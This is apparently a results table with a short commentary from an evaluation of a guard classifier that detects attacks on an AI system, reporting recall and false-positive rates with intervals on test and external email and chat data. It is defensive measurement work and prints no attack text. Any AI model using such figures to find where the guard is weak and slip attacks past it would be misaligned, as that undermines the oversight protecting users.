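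| Data | Attacks | Harmless inputs | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 400 | 2,000 | 83.0% | 0.5% |
| Test | 400 | 2,000 | 80.0% (75.8–83.6%) | 0.7% (0.4–1.2%) |
| External: emails | 300 | 1,500 | 68.0% (62.5–73.0%) | 3.2% (2.4–4.2%) |
| External: support chats | 0 | 3,000 | – | 0.9% (0.6–1.3%) |

For an operator who needs an FPR below 1%, the test split doesn't establish that the guard meets this requirement, because the interval reaches 1.2%. The guard also fails on emails. If email traffic also had a base rate of 0.5%, precision on emails would be about 10%.
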